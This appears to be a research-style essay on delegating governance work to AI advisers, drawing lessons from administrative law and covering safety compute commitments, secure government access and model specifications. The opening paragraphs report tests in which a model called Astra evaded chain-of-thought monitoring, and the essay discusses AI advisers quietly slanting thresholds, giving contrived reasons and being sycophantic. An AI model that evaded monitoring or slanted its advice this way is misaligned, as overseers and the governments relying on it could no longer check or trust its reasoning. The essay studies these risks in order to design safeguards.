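OpenAI points out that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. This is only partly reassuring for policy advice, because changing a recommended threshold from 30% to 40% takes very little reasoning compared with designing an entire inspection scheme, so a slanted figure might leave no trace.

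The trend may continue. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, which repeatedly passes information through the same parts of the model and could let future models do more of their thinking without writing it down. OpenAI is confident that changes in the model's design didn't cause the increase in control. The experts Fortune consulted worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

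Apollo couldn't see Sol's chain of thought during its tests, so a government that wants to read its AI adviser's reasoning may have to negotiate for access. A suspicious passage in that reasoning is a good reason to reject the advice, but finding none is only a weak reason to accept it.

### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to experts they can't fully check. The agencies the US Congress created to regulate medicines and air pollution, for example, know far more about these subjects than its members do. Such an agency may drift from its purpose or come to serve the industry it regulates. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that administrative law, the rules courts and legislatures developed for this problem, offers a model for delegating governance work to AI.

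Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions. If the same test applied to AI systems, telling one to choose a sensible threshold would fail, but telling it to choose the highest threshold that still gives regulators six months' warning of full automation would probably pass, because reviewers could compare the result with the instruction.

Some matters may be too important to delegate to AI, or may need especially clear authorization. Courts similarly require Congress to be explicit when it lets an agency decide a "major question". Caputo suggests people should design critical risk thresholds and rules for autonomous military AI themselves, or at least closely instruct and oversee any AI system that designs them.

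Agencies must also put their reasons and evidence on the record. A judge who can't tell whether a pollution limit is correct can still check whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice. In "hard look" review, the court examines that explanation closely. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court rejected an agency's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, partly because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. The same kind of review could catch an AI adviser that left out an obvious option.

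Finally, an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. Caputo values this process because it adds legitimacy and because the people a rule affects often know things the agency doesn't. He would require AI systems that make governance decisions to consider and respond to such comments.

### Setting a risk threshold

One of Caputo's examples is the threshold at which a developer must fully evaluate the risks of a new AI system. He thinks delegating much of this work could be reasonable because it combines technical evidence from many fields. With his safeguards, the process could run as follows:

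1. People write the principle. They might require a full evaluation early enough to detect any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.
2. The AI system studies past evaluations, proposes a threshold, and records its data, its reasons and the alternatives it rejected.
3. Reviewers trace a sample of the sources, have another model argue for a lower threshold, and check that the proposal answers the strongest objections.
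4. The developer publishes the proposal, and the AI system drafts replies to comments from biologists, rival companies and the public.
5. A named person accepts or rejects the threshold and answers for the decision.

Caputo says only that the final decision "might still need" to rest with an accountable human, which is in some tension with his suggestion that people should design the critical thresholds. The two positions are compatible if the AI system researches and drafts while people choose the principle and make the final decision, but that delegates much less than letting the system set the threshold.

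Human approval, the last step, could also become a formality. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) notes that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful human approval. It recommends that developers not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. By that standard, the person who signs off should at least be able to explain why the threshold isn't lower, and have the time and authority to refuse.

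### Where the analogy breaks down

Agencies work slowly enough for courts and the public to follow. If an AI system proposed a revised threshold every week and each proposal had a 60-day comment period, eight or nine would be open at once. Interest groups could use AI to write comments and agencies could use it to read them, but people might then do little of the writing or reading. A government could instead take public comment on the principle and on upper and lower limits, then let the AI system adjust the threshold within those limits. That would save time, but the public would scrutinize each change less.

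There are also relatively few agencies, and they have different staff, so a court that finds a flaw in one agency's reasoning has usually found a problem in only one area of policy. But the same AI model might advise dozens of agencies. If reviewers find a serious fault in one decision, every other decision that relied on the model should be reviewed too.

The most important difference is that agencies are legally accountable. Legislators can question an agency's head and cut its budget, the president can dismiss many senior officials, and companies can challenge its rules in court. None of this would deter an AI system, so the law would have to hold responsible the official who adopts its decision, and perhaps also the developer if the developer concealed a slant in the system. Accountability matters for legitimacy even when the decision is good, because a company that must pay for an expensive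 evaluation is entitled to know who required it and how to appeal.

Caputo describes his proposals as preliminary and says administrative law doesn't fit many problems in AI governance. Administrative law is also changing. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts often accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. That change still suggests a useful precaution for AI systems: they shouldn't decide how far their own authority extends. If a system's instructions don't make clear whether it may redefine "automated research", a person should decide.

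Both agencies and AI systems can also give reasons that aren't the real ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a plan to ask about citizenship in the US census because the official reason, better enforcement of voting rights law, appeared to be contrived. The justices could tell because internal records contradicted it. Caputo hoped that reading a model's chain of thought might provide a more complete guarantee than courts get from human agencies, but he wrote before OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

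AI does have one advantage over a human agency here, because reviewers can rerun its decision and change one fact at a time, which no court can do with an agency. They could ask for the threshold 100 times with the minister's stated preference in the file and 100 times without it. If the recommended thresholds differed consistently, the preference influenced the advice, whatever reasons the model gave. But a rerun can reveal only the influence of something that reviewers can remove from the file, so it wouldn't expose a preference for high thresholds that the model had acquired in training.

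## What must be prepared in advance

Most checks on AI advice depend on things an office can't put together during an emergency. Reviewers can rerun an adviser's decision only if they have access to the model, and staff can calibrate a citation checker only if they have already labeled examples by hand. Getting good advice also takes preparation. A very capable model is little use to a treaty negotiator if security rules keep it off the negotiator's network.

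| Preparation | What it makes possible | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Records of policy work and negotiations | Training AI on how people reached a decision | People have to keep the records while they work |
| Tests graded by experts | Choosing and training models for policy work | Recruiting experts who can agree on a standard |
| Scaffolds | Better work from existing models | Programming, repeated as models change |
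| Reserved computing power | Plenty of AI labor at the critical time | Company pledges, contracts or laws |
| Secure access | Advice on confidential matters | Security approval and procurement |
| Trained staff | Officials who can question the advice | Hiring and learning, probably over years |
| Model specifications | Predictable behavior toward powerful users | Agreement on the rules, then training and testing |
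| Wider access | Outside scrutiny of whoever has the best advice | Laws and company policy |

### Why a few months could matter

Forethought argues that even a small speed-up can be valuable if it changes the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose AI that can help companies hide training runs from treaty inspectors will arrive in month 20, and AI that can detect the hiding will arrive in month 22. Getting the detector three months earlier would put it ahead of the threat, whereas getting it one month earlier would only cut the dangerous gap from two months to one.

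Nobody knows such dates in advance, but we can estimate how likely a speed-up is to reverse the order. If the detector is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the threat to a year after it, a one-month speed-up has a 1 in 24 chance, or about 4%, of moving its arrival from after the threat to before it. A six-month speed-up has a 25% chance. With ten such pairs of capabilities, speeding up each defense by a month would reverse the order of at least one pair about 35% of the time if the pairs were independent, which they probably aren't, since advances in AI tend to come together.

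So the argument works for capabilities that would arrive close together, and there would be more of these in an intelligence explosion. If AI progress became ten times faster, a 20-month gap between two capabilities would shrink to two months. But a dataset that takes people three months to collect would still take three months. Work that removes a human delay therefore becomes more valuable as AI progress speeds up.

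### Records, tests and scaffolds

A finished law is a poor example for training an AI system in policy work because it leaves out most of the reasoning. The file on the reporting law would be more useful if it included the thresholds the drafters rejected, companies' objections, and the reasons for each change. Forethought recommends saving such intermediate material, including notes and conversations, and building collections of known mistakes. Claude Code's outdated definition in the postal voting study would make a good entry because the case includes the original instructions, the law Claude Code overlooked, and how much the results changed.

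Offices can also reorganize their work to make it easier to automate. Forethought suggests starting with frequent tasks that have clear inputs and outputs, and using standard templates for them. By that standard, an office would start with summarizing responses to a consultation rather than deciding what a law should achieve.

Policy work also needs tests that developers can train models against. Forethought's example is AlphaGo, which improved by playing Go against itself and learning from who won. Policy memos have no such clear result, so experts would have to grade them. If three experts each spent two hours grading the answer to each of 200 policy questions, that would take 1,200 hours, or three weeks for ten people working full time. Finding ten qualified people who agree on what makes a good answer could take much longer. The questions would also have to stay private so that models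 didn't learn the answers in training. Forethought suggests that a prize for better tests might sometimes achieve more than collecting data directly.

Scaffolds are quicker to build, but the next generation of models may make them obsolete. Forethought thinks they can still be worth building if the improvement comes at a critical time or helps produce training data sooner. A government could therefore leave most of the programming until late, as long as it already had the programmers and a way to test whether their scaffold worked.

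### How many people should work on this

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think about 30% of people in the existential risk field should focus on useful AI applications now, and that the right share could easily exceed half by the time these applications are important. One person who improves what AI systems do can direct far more labor than they could supply themselves, and few people have explored the area. Many projects can also run in parallel, while people who try to influence politics often compete for a few positions.

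A reader on an online forum put the share closer to 5%. They expect companies to build most forecasting and negotiation tools anyway, since politicians want to know which policies will be popular and businesses want help with mergers. The main gap would be automated research on AI safety, governance and strategy, which fewer companies have a reason to pay for. Specialists in these subjects already have much of the best training data, and the reader thinks it would be cheap to collect later. Most organizations keep old documents because storing them costs less than sorting them, so developers could ask for notes and drafts when they needed them. Some organizations might prefer to train models on their own files to keep them confidential.

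The proposal's defenders replied that their argument is about timing, so it doesn't help much that markets will eventually build the tools. The most useful tools for reasoning and coordination also may not be the most profitable. One could equally say that automated safety research will take care of itself, because whoever leads the race to advanced AI has an obvious interest in it. The defenders added that the reader had considered too few kinds of data. People in many fields reason well about hard questions, and existential risk specialists have no special access to records of high-stakes international negotiations. The reader largely agreed, suggested that top forecasters record their work, and wasn't sure how much the two sides disagreed.

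The reader is probably right that documents will be easy to collect, but many of the reasons behind a decision are never written down. A diplomat who remembers now why her government dropped a demand may have forgotten in three years. Still, persuading people to record such things doesn't require 30% of a field. The reader's point about markets has since held up well for forecasting, which companies now sell for a few dollars a question. It has held up less well for treaty verification, where AI tools have few customers and are still mostly proposals. The 5% doesn't come from a calculation either, and the better figure depends on how many of the neglected tools need specialists to build them.

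Companies' charitable money could pay for some of this work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new fund. The fund could donate to nonprofits and help address AI's effect on jobs, which Anthropic had already committed $200 million to studying and dealing with. But the fund can't pay for lobbying, and a pledge of shares doesn't reserve any AI labor.

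### Reserving computing power

In October 2025, Wiblin noted that no developer had made a numerical commitment on AI labor, and none is known to have made one since. On November 19, 2026, ptd (2026) was still asking for one in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd bases the 25% figure on a loose analogy with the share of a nuclear plant's construction cost that goes to safety, and concedes that 25% wouldn't be enough.

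Even a numerical pledge can fail. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured, over the next four years, to a team working on how to align superintelligent AI. In May 2024 the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned and said the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

Anthropic has published a measurement, rather than a pledge, of the computing power it devotes to safety. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026. The share was about 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that the company calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capabilities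 equally.

If that 12% carried over to a company with AI labor equal to 100,000 researchers, the equivalent of about 12,000 would work on safety, far more than the 100 warned of in Cotra's interview. But data from one week in July is little evidence of what a company would do when a rival was about to overtake it. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these numbers and, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, would expect them to change if companies coordinated on the pace of development.

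Several proposals would turn such measurements into rules. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) suggests that the US government require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including most capability research. Auditors would check that companies had published the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions, rather than judge whether each project helped safety. The reason is that a company has little incentive to publish research that would help its rivals catch up. A public AI-written analysis of a treaty could easily meet this requirement, but confidential governance work, such as advice to a negotiating team, would need one of the exceptions.

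*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log everything they run and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to verify. Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of the projects that the company said didn't advance capabilities. Work that benefited capabilities would count as capability research even if it also helped safety. Dean and Larsen admit that companies under pressure could cheat the basic version, and estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That is close to the entire safety share Anthropic reported, so the audit might not reliably detect a small breach of a company's commitment.

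Companies may hesitate to commit before they know which safety research will work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this choice and finds that companies lose little by committing a fixed share of computing power to safety early, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. In the model, that computing power can come from customers or from capability research. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early lowers that chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research helps, which nobody has measured, so the result is mainly a reason not to delay just because the research is uncertain.

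A company that fears losing ground might commit to slowing capability research only if its rivals did too. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such a joint promise could break US antitrust law, because it might count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. An existing law on cooperative research gives only partial protection. Congress could write an exemption in advance. Without one, companies that wanted to cooperate might spend the critical months consulting lawyers. The Institute for Progress proposes giving companies incentives to move computing power and staff into safety, new applications and society's resilience once automated research crosses a danger threshold.

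None of these plans sets aside a share for governance research. Governments could buy much of the AI labor for it themselves, since analyzing a treaty, unlike some alignment research, doesn't require access to a model's internals. At $3,000 per project, the budget each of Kirgis's agents had, a thousand policy projects would cost $3 million. Access is a harder problem than funding, because a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might keep its best model for its own research. A government would therefore want to sign a contract beforehand that guarantees it a certain amount of computing power and access to the newest model.

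### Secure access and trained staff

In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse observed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that US and British civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best publicly available AI models. They recommended that governments revise or waive the rules that made this difficult, negotiate confidentiality agreements that cover future models, and start training staff.

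Some of this preparation has become easier. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their business products to US federal agencies for $1 for a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which once banned military uses of their models, now seek defense partnerships. The index's reviewers consider this shift a risk. It may also mean that defense ministries get capable advisers before the diplomats or legislators who are supposed to restrain them do.

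Cheap licenses don't guarantee access to the newest models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. An office that depended on a suspended model would lose its AI advice during the suspension. A second approved model would protect against this, but staff would need some practice with it.

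Approval also has to keep up with new model releases. If a security review takes six months and a developer releases a model every three, officials will be two models behind when they start work. A government could instead approve the secure computers, the contract and the rules for handling data once, and then give each new model only a short test. The contract should settle whether the developer may keep or train on officials' questions, who can read the logs, and whether reviewers can see the model's reasoning.

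Training people takes longer than buying software. Officials who have used weaker AI advisers for two years will have seen them make mistakes and will know which questions to ask. Government hiring can make it harder to build a skilled staff. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that rigid procedures often reject skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications, and they suggest higher salaries for experts in AI policy, computer hardware and information security.

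Access and training still won't help a leader who doesn't want advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but often choose advisers for their loyalty or ideology. They might choose AI advisers the same way.

### How an adviser should treat a powerful user

A model specification sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. When a model advises a head of government, the difficult cases are those where helping the user might harm the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what a model should do if its instructions are to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. The specification would have to set out how confident the model must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

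One proposal is for models to decline to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even when these are legal. This could stop a leader from using AI to get around officials who might refuse to cooperate. But it would also give private companies a say over what elected governments can do, and a company might write the rule to suit itself. Publishing the model's specification and letting legislatures debate it would reduce that problem, but some leaders would still choose a more obedient model.

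Developers have begun to write such rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power, and OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to be sycophantic. A written rule doesn't ensure the behavior, as Claude's sycophantic advice about relationships shows. Advice to a minister would therefore need its own tests. For example, testers could ask for help weakening the reporting law to favor a donor, first as a junior official and then as the minister, and compare the replies.

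A specification could also help with treaties. If a rival government could verify that a military's AI systems follow published rules, it could better predict how those systems would act in a crisis. Rewriting a specification can take only an afternoon, but training a model to follow it and testing the result take much longer, and getting two governments to agree on the text could take longer still.

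### Access beyond a few companies and leaders

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe possible outcomes ranging from superintelligent advice for only the heads of AI companies to models that anyone can download. They favor wide access, except to especially dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons. If a government used the best AI adviser to propose the reporting law, opposition parties, courts and journalists with much weaker advisers would find it hard to challenge the details. A small country would have the same difficulty in treaty talks.

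Downloadable models spread access most widely, but nobody can withdraw them if they turn out to be dangerous. Restricted tiers like those for GPT-5.6 are a possible compromise, because most policy work doesn't need a model's most dangerous skills. A legislature comparing drafts of the reporting law could use the public tier. Inspectors looking for engineered viruses or hidden cyberweapons would need a restricted one, and someone would have to decide which countries' inspectors qualified. If nobody has decided before an explosion begins, the company or government that controls the best model will probably decide alone.

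### The risk of speeding up AI in general

Preparing useful applications could also speed up AI as a whole. Suppose the project that brings the treaty detector forward by three months also brings the hiding technique forward by one. The detector then gains only two months on the hiding technique, and its chance of overtaking it falls from 3 in 24 to 2 in 24. Everyone also has one month less to prepare for everything else. If the project sped up both equally, the detector would gain no time on the hiding technique, and everyone would still have less time for other preparation.

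The risk differs a lot between preparations. Records of treaty talks would probably contribute little to AI research. But tests and scaffolds that help a model plan long projects, notice a bad assumption and decide when to abandon an approach would improve the skills that Opus 4.8 lacked in open-ended AI research. Those are also the skills that strategy research needs most. Even the reader who favored the 5% figure thought forecasting AI had more potential for harmful use than some of the other tools.

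MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting an explosion earlier could make it slower, because faster progress now could use up some of the easy software improvements. That would leave more time with helpful AI before the hardest decisions. This is a risky bet, because it gives up time that people certainly have in exchange for a slower peak that may not happen. Procurement reform, staff training, antitrust exemptions and rules for advisers don't depend on that bet and add little to AI capabilities, so even people who think AI is advancing too fast have good reason to start on them now.
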